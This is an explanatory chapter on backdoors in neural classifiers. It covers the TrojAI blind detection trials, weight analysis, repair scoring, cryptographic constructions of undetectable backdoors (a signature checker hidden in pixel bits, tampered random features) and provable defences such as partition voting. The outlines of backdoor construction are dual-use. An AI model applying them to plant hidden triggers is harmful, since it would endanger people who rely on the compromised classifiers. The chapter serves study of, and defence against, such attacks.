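An alarm marks an input as suspicious but doesn't show what the correct classification is. The simplest response is to reject the input, as one method tested in the US research programme on backdoors does. On a road this can be as dangerous as the attack, because if the software discards a suspicious image of a stop sign, the car behaves as if the sign weren't there. An attacker could then hide a sign with any pattern that raises an alarm, even if the car's model has no backdoor.

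A vehicle could instead ignore the new reading and use an earlier sighting or a map, slow down gently and alert the driver. However, a driver who gets several false warnings a minute will soon ignore all of them. If the sign could be either "stop" or "80 km/h", stopping is the more cautious choice, but braking hard for a false alarm could cause a rear-end collision. If TRACE indicates that a trigger may be hiding an object, there is no reading to fall back on, so the car would have to check that part of the road with radar or LiDAR.

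Xin and Lv oppose simply rejecting voice commands because this would also frustrate legitimate users. They propose cleaning the recording instead, but the device might then get the word wrong in four out of ten cases, which is hard to justify for a command that moves something. Asking the user to confirm the command is safer in most homes.

A voice-controlled machine's response to a suspicious recording should depend on the word it recognizes. It can wait for confirmation before acting on "go", but it should usually obey "stop" immediately, because an unnecessary halt tends to do less harm than a missed one. If the backdoor turns "stop" into "go", the machine would keep moving while it waited for confirmation, so it should pause whenever it requests confirmation.

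## Blind trials of detectors: the TrojAI programme

Most of the detection rates in the last two sections come from researchers who tested their own methods on models they had backdoored themselves. In a blind trial, someone else prepares the models and keeps secret which ones have backdoors. TrojAI, the programme that tested ODSCAN, worked this way. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started it in 2020, and Reese and colleagues published its final report in January 2026.

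### Hidden models on a government server

NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models for the trials and put backdoors in about half of them. The models worked with images, text, malware and simulated robots. The report's table of datasets lists no speech round, so the trials provide no evidence about voice command recognisers.

For most rounds, NIST divided the models into a training set, a test set and a holdout set. It published the training set with the answers and kept the other two hidden. Each team uploaded its detector as a finished program. NIST ran it on a machine without a network connection and posted the score on a public leaderboard. NIST ran the detectors itself because the programme was meant to produce methods that work unattended. If the teams had received the test models, researchers could have examined suspicious ones by hand.

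Teams could submit a new version about every twelve hours, so they could gradually adapt their detectors to the test models by watching their scores. The holdout models were meant to reveal such adaptation. In the first round, several teams also met the success criterion on the holdout models, according to NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020), so repeated attempts don't explain their test scores.

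The trials were only partly blind, because the teams could learn what kinds of backdoor to expect. In the first four rounds, they had at least 1,000 published models to learn from, and the hidden models were made by the same process. A car maker checking one supplier's model has no comparable set of examples. NIST shrank the training sets over the years, in some cases to one clean and one backdoored model, partly to make the task more realistic.

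### Two ways of scoring a detector

For each model, a detector gave a probability $p$ that it had a backdoor. NIST first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which is $-\ln p$ for a backdoored model and $-\ln(1-p)$ for a clean one, averaged over all models. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.69. A detector that gives a clean model a 99% chance of having a backdoor scores 4.6 on that model, so a few confident mistakes can raise the average a lot. In August 2020, one team's detector ranked models better than chance but had a cross-entropy of 6.19, about nine times the score for always answering 50%. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities to avoid such penalties, but this did little to improve detection.

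NIST therefore switched to AUROC (written ROC-AUC in the report), which depends only on how well a detector ranks backdoored models above clean ones. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

AUROC summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds, but a buyer has to choose one. Suppose the scores of clean and backdoored models follow two bell curves of equal width, and the detector has an AUROC of 0.92. If the buyer accepts false alarms on 5% of clean models, the detector finds about 63% of the backdoored ones. At 1% false alarms, it finds only about 37%.

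### Polygons and colour filters

The early rounds used classifiers of invented traffic signs. A program pasted signs onto street photographs, added the trigger to some of the pictures and changed the labels of those pictures. In the first round, the trigger was a single-colour polygon with up to 12 sides, at a particular place on the sign. NIST's *image-classification-jun2020* describes five sign classes per model and pictures that varied in weather, viewing angle and image noise. According to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, each model used one of three network designs.

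Over the image rounds, NIST made the triggers harder to find by adding conditions. A polygon might work only on one class of sign, at one place in the picture or in one colour. To teach a model such a condition, NIST also put the polygon on signs of other classes and left their labels correct. A model could have up to four triggers, and one class of sign could have two that led to different wrong answers. Some triggers were colour filters, such as sepia, that tinted the whole picture, so a scanner that searches for a small patch misses them.

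All of these triggers were digital, and the signs were pasted in too, so a detector that scored well might still miss a backdoor trained on photographs of real objects. Neural Cleanse, for example, missed most of the face recognition models with physical triggers.

NIST also left out 28,235 other models, some because they were surplus and others because they missed its accuracy requirements. A public model hub does not screen models for accuracy in this way, and a detector may easily mistake a badly trained model for a backdoored one.

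### Results round by round

The table compares the best reported AUROCs for trigger inversion and weight analysis. Trigger inversion searches for an input change that forces a wrong answer, while weight analysis examines only the numbers stored in the model.

| Round | Models in total | Hidden test models | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs, June 2020 | 1,200 | 100 | 0.91 | – |
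| Signs, August 2020 | 1,392 | 144 | 0.91 | – |
| Signs, December 2020 | 1,584 | 288 | 0.92 | – |
| Signs, February 2021 | 1,583 | 288 | 0.93 | – |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 432 | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Signs, September 2022 | 720 | 216 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 486 | 185 | 0.93 | 0.75 |

The scores of the first four rounds are too close to rank. With 100 to 288 test models, an AUROC near 0.9 has a margin of error of roughly 0.03 to 0.06. Still, the best teams maintained similar scores as the triggers became more varied, while others declined. The inversion method from Indiana University Bloomington, for example, fell from 0.71 in August 2020 to 0.65 and then 0.61 in the next two rounds.

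According to NIST's *Round 3 Test Dataset*, the models in the December 2020 round were adversarially trained, meaning that their training included pictures altered to fool them. This change may have made detection easier, because such models have fewer accidental weaknesses that a scanner could mistake for a backdoor.

The object detection rounds added triggers that made models miss objects, detect objects that weren't there or report them in the wrong place. Some triggers affected every object of a class. NIST used both composite scenes and real photographs. In one real street scene, the trigger was in the middle of a roundabout, where it could be mistaken for public art.

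The main obstacle in the August 2022 round was the time limit of 10 minutes per model. Existing scanners such as ABS and Neural Cleanse needed 50 hours on average. A customised version of ODSCAN won, and ODSCAN itself came second with a score of 0.951.

That round had only two detector designs and one image collection. In February 2023, NIST used more designs and several collections. ODSCAN still reached 0.926, but a weight analysis method that had scored 0.96 in the earlier round dropped to 0.52, which is close to random guessing.

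### Reading the weights

Weight analysis examines a suspect model's weights without running the model or using any pictures. In a typical version, a program summarises each layer's weights by their smallest, largest and average values and a few measures of the layer's structure. It does this for many models known to be clean or backdoored, then trains an ordinary classifier on the summaries. Checking a new model then takes one quick calculation instead of a long search.

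One of the simplest methods looks only at the last layer, which has one row of weights per class. If a sticker turns every sign into "80 km/h", that class has to accept the features of all kinds of signs, so its row tends to collect unusually large positive weights. The program adds up each row and applies Dixon's Q-test for a single outlier:

$$Q = \frac{\text{gap between the outlier and its nearest neighbour}}{\text{gap between the largest and smallest value}}$$

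Suppose six classes have row sums of 2.1, 2.3, 2.4, 2.6, 2.7 and 6.0. Then $Q = 3.3 / 3.9 = 0.85$. For six values, a $Q$ above about 0.63 is significant at the 5% level, so the last class looks suspicious. The method was designed for triggers that work on every class. A trigger that works only on stop signs would probably produce a smaller outlier, because "80 km/h" then has to accept the features of only one other class.

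Comparing individual weights across models is harder because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons together with their connections changes the list of weights but not the model's outputs. One team avoided this problem by sorting the weights of each layer by size. In a separate competition, sorting raised the AUROC from 0.44 to 0.90 on classifiers trained from scratch on the traffic sign dataset GTSRB.

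On models from the September 2022 round, sorting made detection worse, and for one network design the AUROC fell from 1.0 to 0.80. These models had apparently been fine-tuned from shared starting points, so their neurons were already in the same order, and sorting threw away useful information about position. A shared starting point generally makes weight analysis much easier, since the detector can subtract the original weights and examine only what changed. This probably helps explain the 0.99 in the table. Reese and colleagues don't say whether that figure and the 0.96 for August 2022 come from the hidden test models.

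Weight analysis gets less reliable as models grow, because a large network can spread a backdoor over many tiny changes, and it doesn't produce a trigger. A patch that makes the classifier read stop signs as speed limits is much better evidence for a buyer to show a supplier than a suspicion score. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the trials, especially as models got larger, but suggest that fast weight analysis could pick out the models worth a slower search.

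### Detectors that fitted one round too well

NIST also tested the detectors submitted in the second, third and fourth rounds on models from the other two rounds. A detector that the Perspecta-PurdueRutgers team built for the second round did well on that round's models, generalised only slightly to the third round and did poorly on the fourth. ARM-UCSD's detectors did well on the third round and poorly on the other two. By the fourth round, Perspecta-PurdueRutgers had detectors that did well on the second and fourth rounds and reasonably well on the third.

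The report counts this last result as a success, since some teams' detectors became more general over time. But a detector that works on older rounds may have learned from them. NIST published the hidden models after a round closed, so by 2021 a team could have trained its detector on the 2020 models. Old detectors did poorly on newer models, which is a test closer to what a buyer faces.

Within a round, detectors often did better on the published training models than on the hidden ones. In the fourth round, three early submissions by Perspecta-PurdueRutgers scored very well on the training models but poorly on the test models. The team's next version did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and beat the round's target. Test and holdout scores were similar, so there was no sign that teams had worked out the test answers through repeated submissions.

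NIST itself warns that a leaderboard score applies only to the dataset in question and does not measure a detector's general quality.

### Weaknesses that nobody planted

False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme. Many came from natural trojans, which are shortcuts a model learns by accident. If most of the cows in a model's training images are on grass, the model may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker who discovers this can use grass much like a planted trigger.

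If a patch that looks like an "8" covers the "3" on a 30 km/h sign, even a classifier without a backdoor would label the sign as 80 km/h, and a scanner might wrongly report this as a backdoor.

A programme method called Ex-Ray tries to sort out such cases. Applied to this example, it works in three steps:

1. It finds the smallest set of neurons that separates the two classes. If Ex-Ray copies the outputs of these neurons from an "80" picture into the processing of a "30" picture, the answer changes to "80", and the reverse also works.
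2. It finds the neurons that account for the effect of the suspicious patch in the same way.
3. If the two sets largely overlap, it treats the patch as natural, because the patch only imitates a real difference between the signs. A yellow square that acts through other neurons remains suspect.

Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of ABS by 17% to 41% and that of Neural Cleanse by 25%. An attacker who knew about Ex-Ray could try to design a trigger that uses the same neurons as the real difference between two classes.

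A classifier's behaviour alone often can't show whether someone planted a weakness. The car misreads the sign either way, but the cause affects what the buyer does next. A planted backdoor casts doubt on everything else from that supplier, though retraining on trusted data should remove the backdoor itself. A natural trojan, which arises without an attacker, may come back after retraining if the trusted data contain the same shortcut.

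### Removing a backdoor from sign classifiers

In 2024, the programme tested whether teams could repair sign classifiers instead of just flagging them. NIST scored the repairs by a measure called fidelity, which multiplies the share of the attack's success that the repair eliminated by the share of clean accuracy that the model kept:

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{Accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{Accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

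ASR is the attack success rate. For a model that never had a backdoor, the first factor is set to 1, so only lost accuracy counts.

| Method | Attack success rate afterwards | Clean accuracy, backdoored models | Clean accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious pictures | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting the network's activity | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

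The 0.97 in the last row of the table is probably a mistake. If the attack success rate and the accuracy were both close to 100% before the repair, a backdoored model in that row scores 0.93 × 0.96 = 0.89 and a clean one scores 0.98. If half the models are clean, the average is 0.94. The report's text also gives 0.94, and the same calculation reproduces the other two scores in the table.

By this calculation, a method that does nothing scores 0.50, because it gets 0 on every backdoored model and 1 on every clean one. Weight pruning scores only slightly higher, because it stopped most of the attacks but roughly halved the clean models' accuracy.

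The two better methods, both from the research institute SRI, use a second network that receives the classifier's internal activity for the incoming picture and for 300 reference pictures. One version decides whether to reject the picture, and the other changes the activity so that the classifier gives the right answer. SRI trained the second network on 288 sign classifiers from the September 2022 round, half of them backdoored, with up to 20 clean and 20 triggered pictures from each.

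Reese and colleagues nevertheless call complete removal an unsolved problem. The high score is consistent with this because the best method leaves the backdoor in the classifier and uses a second network to correct its effects. Anyone who runs the classifier without the second network is still exposed to the backdoor.

An average of 7% can also hide a serious failure on a single model. The hidden test set had 24 models. If 12 were backdoored, the average would still be 7% if the attack worked 84% of the time on one of them and never on the other eleven.

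The method also depends on good reference pictures. In a separate test on models from the September 2022 round, using pictures from a different source raised the remaining attack success rate from 18% to 29%. When five of the 300 reference pictures contained triggers, the rate rose to 26%, although training the second network with such pictures lowered it to 20%.

Other methods change the weights. SEAM, for example, trains the model on clean pictures with random labels until it has forgotten both its normal task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the normal task with a small set of correctly labelled pictures. A buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't calculate the fidelity of any repair, because that requires testing whether the trigger still works, which NIST could do because it knew every trigger. The buyer can measure only how much accuracy the model has lost in the repair.

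## What can be proved about detection

A blind trial tests only the kinds of backdoor that its designers thought to include, however many models it contains, whereas a mathematical proof can cover every possible detector or every possible attack, as long as its assumptions hold. Cryptographers have proved that certain backdoors can't be detected with any realistic amount of computing. Other proofs favour the defender, but most of them concern weak attackers or models much simpler than a sign classifier.

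### A backdoor that opens only with a secret key

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues consider an attacker who trains a model for a client and keeps a secret key. The key lets the attacker change the model's answer to any input by altering that input slightly.

Their most general construction uses digital signatures, the technique that lets a phone check whether a software update comes from its manufacturer. The manufacturer's secret key turns a message into a signature that fits only that message. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but forging one is computationally infeasible. The backdoor works as follows:

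1. The attacker takes an honest classifier $h$ and creates a pair of keys.
2. They add a small signature checker, containing the public key, that runs alongside the classifier. It treats one part of each input as a message $m$ and the rest, such as the lowest bits of some pixels, as a possible signature $z$.
3. In an ordinary picture, $z$ is not a valid signature of $m$, so the honest answer goes through.
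4. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker signs $m$ with the secret key and writes the signature in place of $z$. The checker then replaces the answer.

In symbols, the client receives

$$\tilde h(m,z) = \begin{cases} \text{the attacker's answer} & \text{if } z \text{ is a valid signature of } m \\ h(m,z) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A defender who can only send inputs and read the answers can't distinguish this classifier from the honest one. This holds for any type of model, provided that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and nearly all modern cryptography depends on them. Even a defender who has the weights can't find a single input on which the two classifiers differ. They may notice the signature checker, though, because the construction doesn't hide it.

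Fine-tuning does not always remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to modify any network so that further training by gradient descent, the standard method, leaves every weight unchanged. A client who tried to adapt such a model to new signs would presumably notice that the training had no effect. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a working version for image classification. Its main drawback is the computation needed to check the signature.

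### Hiding a backdoor from someone who reads the weights

It is harder to hide a backdoor from a defender who has all the weights and the training data, since this defender can also run every test available to someone with query access. Goldwasser and colleagues achieved this for two simple kinds of network. One uses random Fourier features and has a single hidden layer:

$$h(x) = \text{sign}\left(\sum_i w_i \cos\left(2\pi (g_i \cdot x + b_i)\right)\right)$$

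Training sets only the output weights $w_i$, and the random numbers in the lists $g_i$ stay fixed. The attacker draws these numbers from a slightly different distribution, so that every product $g_i \cdot s$ with a secret pattern $s$ is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding $s$ to a picture shifts each cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign and therefore the answer. Detecting the altered numbers would require solving lattice problems, and much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers also relies on such problems being hard.

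This attacker can run the agreed training program on the client's own data and tamper only with the random numbers. However, anyone who compares one triggered picture with its original learns $s$ and can use it on every other picture. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) also point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the secret can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as those the backdoor provides, so the secret gives the attacker no real advantage.

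Their construction works in deep networks, and even a defender with unlimited computing power could do at most slightly better than guessing whether a network contains the backdoor. It requires a fixed random first layer that compresses the input, later layers that roughly preserve distances, and whole-number inputs. Unlike the backdoors described so far, it lets the attacker turn any input into a very different one that gets almost the same output. Networks of this type without the backdoor also contain such pairs, but nobody can find them efficiently without the attacker's secret.

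| Construction | Type of model | What the defender has | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Any | Query access | One-way functions exist |
| Random Fourier features | One hidden layer, cosines | Weights and training data | Lattice problems are hard |
| Random ReLU network | One hidden layer, negative values set to zero | Weights and training data | Finding a faint pattern in a few of many coordinates (sparse PCA) is hard |
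| Obfuscated network | General, if honest training also ends by scrambling the model | Weights | Secure program obfuscation exists |
| Random first layer | Deep, with the constraints above | Weights and unlimited computing | None for hiding; lattice problems to stop others using the backdoor |

The fourth row comes from *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024). Obfuscation here means rewriting a program so that it behaves the same but its workings can't be recovered. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this far from practical. Two later papers come closer to ordinary image classifiers. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends the sparse PCA approach to pre-trained networks. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) reports that its backdoors withstood selected defences, which is weaker evidence than a proof.

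### Why a sticker or sound is a poor carrier

A signature must reach the checker with every bit correct. A common signature format has 512 bits. If a camera read each bit correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, it would read all 512 correctly in only 0.6% of pictures. The signature must also match the rest of the picture, whose pixel values the attacker can't know until the camera records them.

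An attacker could print both message and signature on a sticker, like a QR code, and add error-correcting bits, which Goldwasser and colleagues note can make their backdoor tolerate some noise. But 512 bits need a grid of at least 23 by 23 cells. With two camera pixels per cell, the sticker would have to be about 28 cm wide for the example camera used earlier to read it at 10 metres. Anyone who photographed the sticker could print a copy that worked just as well. A loudspeaker could play the bits as tones, but the recogniser would then need a decoder that copes with echo and an unknown starting time.

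The random-feature backdoor is also fragile. Suppose $g_i \cdot s$ is 20.5 for one of the cosines and poor light weakens the pattern by 2%. The product falls to 20.09, which is almost a whole number, so that cosine barely changes.

None of this rules out a robust physical version, and an attacker who can edit the image file doesn't face these obstacles. But Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only supply falsely labelled data can't plant a trigger of this cryptographic kind. If a training program can learn the trigger from labelled examples, a defender with equally many examples can run the same program to get a trigger recogniser, so a rule too hard for the defender to learn this way is also too hard for the model.

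The defender needs examples labelled by whether they contain the trigger, which a car maker that suspects its model usually lacks. The proof also does not cover attackers who set weights directly or tailor the training images to the trigger, as some clean-label attacks do. Kaneko ran the experiments on language models, not image or speech classifiers.

### A game the defender can win

The undetectability proofs concern a defender who has never seen the trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, instead ask whether a defender can recognise the trigger when it arrives. They define this as a game:

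1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest classifier $f$ from a known class $\mathcal{F}$.
2. A random draw from that distribution selects the trigger $x^*$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored classifier $f^*$ from the same class. It must give a different answer from $f$ on $x^*$, but may differ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
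4. With equal probability, the defender receives either $f$ and a random input or $f^*$ and $x^*$. The defender can read the whole model and has to say which pair it is.

The random draw matters because an attacker who could choose the trigger could also swap the roles of the honest and backdoored classifiers. The defender would then have no way to tell which was the original.

The main theorem depends on the class's VC dimension, $d$. This is the largest number of inputs to which classifiers in the class can give every possible combination of two labels. For classifiers that only check whether a picture is brighter than some threshold, $d$ is 1, because none of them can call the darker of two pictures "bright" and the brighter one "dark". With unlimited computing, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

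$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". The defender can therefore win almost every time if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$.

To check whether an input triggers a backdoor, the defender has the suspect model label some random inputs, trains a new classifier on them, and uses it to predict the label of the input being checked. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the vote contradicts the suspect model, the defender flags the input. Each sample has to be small enough that it probably contains none of the inputs whose labels the attacker changed.

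With a VC dimension of $d = 10$ and $\varepsilon$ of one in 100,000, the proof allows samples of about 20,000 inputs and an error rate of about 0.15%. But a neural network's VC dimension can equal or exceed its number of weights. For the earlier small voice command network, which has about 285,000 weights, the same calculation guarantees 95% confidence only if the backdoor changes fewer than about one input in 85 million.

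Defence is harder when the defender has limited computing power. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any efficiently learnable class of functions. But under standard assumptions about obfuscation, none exists for all reasonably sized logic circuits. Neural networks can implement such circuits, so under the same assumptions no efficient defence works for all neural networks. For decision trees, which classify by a series of yes-or-no questions, defence can be very fast. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to check whether the input needed unusually many questions, because a tree needs many questions to single out a few inputs.

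The guarantee assumes that the trigger is drawn at random from the inputs used to evaluate the model. It doesn't cover a Post-it note on a stop sign, because the attacker chooses the note for being unusual.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some methods make a backdoor harmless without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares them to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

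The idea comes from self-correcting programs. Suppose a calculator gives wrong answers to a few sums, possibly including 58 + 21. The user picks a random number, say 13, asks for 58 + 13 and 21 − 13, and adds the results, 71 and 8, to get 79. The calculator is never asked for 58 + 21 itself. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

A similar method works for a model if the correct output is close to a linear function of the input. The defender queries the model at two random points on a straight line through the suspicious input, extrapolates to that input, repeats this several times, and takes the median. The defender doesn't need the weights, but the method can greatly amplify errors. In the basic version, for a spectrogram of 784 numbers, the model's error on most inputs must be about 15,700 times smaller than the error the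 defender will accept in the final estimate.

Similar results hold for polynomials and for some functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees. No one has shown that a road sign's label is close to any such function of its pixels, so these guarantees don't apply to sign classifiers.

The 2022 undetectability paper proves that a seemingly simpler defence, adding random noise to the input and averaging the answers, can neutralise a backdoor if the noise is much larger than the change made by the trigger and the correct answers vary smoothly. However, an attacker who knows the amount of noise can defeat this by making the model wrong on all the inputs around the chosen one. Noise strong enough to hide a yellow sticker would probably also make the sign unreadable.

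### Partition voting

A developer who controls training can limit the influence of each example. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into $k$ separate parts, trains one model on each, and classifies by a vote among the models. The sum of a picture's pixel values alone determines which part it belongs to, so adding a picture changes only one part and at most one vote.

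Suppose 100 models classify a sign, with 60 votes for "stop", 25 for "80 km/h" and 15 for other signs. In the worst case, each added picture moves one vote from "stop" to "80 km/h". After 17 additions the vote is 43 to 42, and after 18 it is 42 to 43. The guarantee, called a certificate, therefore covers 17 added pictures. In general, it covers

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

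additions or removals, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up. The term $t$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Altering an existing picture counts as one removal and one addition and can affect two parts, so the same vote covers only eight altered pictures.

The certificate also applies to a sign with a sticker on it, and the developer doesn't need to know which data are poisoned. If the vote on that sign is 60 to 25 and the attacker altered at most eight pictures, clean data would have produced the same answer. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that this stops a backdoor only if the trigger wouldn't also fool models trained on clean data.

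Levine and Feizi tested the method on GTSRB:

| Number of models | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate (additions or removals) | Training time per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 | 2.64 minutes |
| 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 | 1.60 minutes |

With 50 models, at least half of the test pictures were correctly classified and certified against 20 additions to or removals from the training set, equivalent to altering ten pictures, or 0.026% of the set. The clean-label attack with faint stripes altered about 200 pictures. Using more models allows larger certificates in principle, but with 100 models, each had only about 390 pictures from which to learn 43 classes.

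A version that protects only against changed labels did much better. With 400 models, it was 95.8% accurate and had a median certificate of 176 labels. But it assumes the pictures are trustworthy and trains shared early layers on all of them, so its guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who also adds stickers to them.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets larger certificates by using each example to train several models. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is right, such improvements are limited, because partition voting with the most data-efficient learning method is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

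Training the 50 models takes a little over two hours on one graphics processor, which is manageable for a car maker. The delay during use is a more serious problem, because every model has to classify every sign. At the 4.63 milliseconds per picture measured for a small GTSRB classifier in the STRIP tests, running 50 models in turn would take 232 milliseconds, or about seven frames at 30 frames a second. Running them in parallel would be faster but require more hardware. On a voice device that takes 20 milliseconds per model, using 50 models would add almost a second to each command.

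### What the proofs mean for methods without one

The impossibility results rule out a scanner that works on every model. Neural Cleanse, ABS and any future program that runs in a reasonable time will fail on the random-feature construction unless they can solve the underlying lattice problem. The proofs don't explain why Neural Cleanse missed the bandanas, since those backdoors were in ordinary face recognition networks without cryptographic protection. High scores in the TrojAI trials don't contradict the proofs, because the hidden models had conventional triggers.

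The proofs rule out less for checks made while the classifier is in use. The basic signature backdoor can't be detected without a triggered picture, but changing a few pixels of such a picture should invalidate the signature and restore the classifier's normal answer. A check that makes small changes, as STEP does for sound, could detect this. STRIP probably wouldn't, because blending in another picture also destroys the signature, so the classifier responds as it would to a clean picture. An attacker could use error-correcting codes to evade checks that make small changes as well.

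A certificate is useful only if the attacker altered no more examples than it covers, and a developer rarely knows how many were altered. It also doesn't apply if a supplier trained the model or someone later changed its weights. For an outside supplier, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a cryptographic proof that the supplier ran the agreed training program correctly, using random numbers that the client provides or can verify. Producing such a proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself, and it doesn't protect a client who relies on the supplier to design the training.
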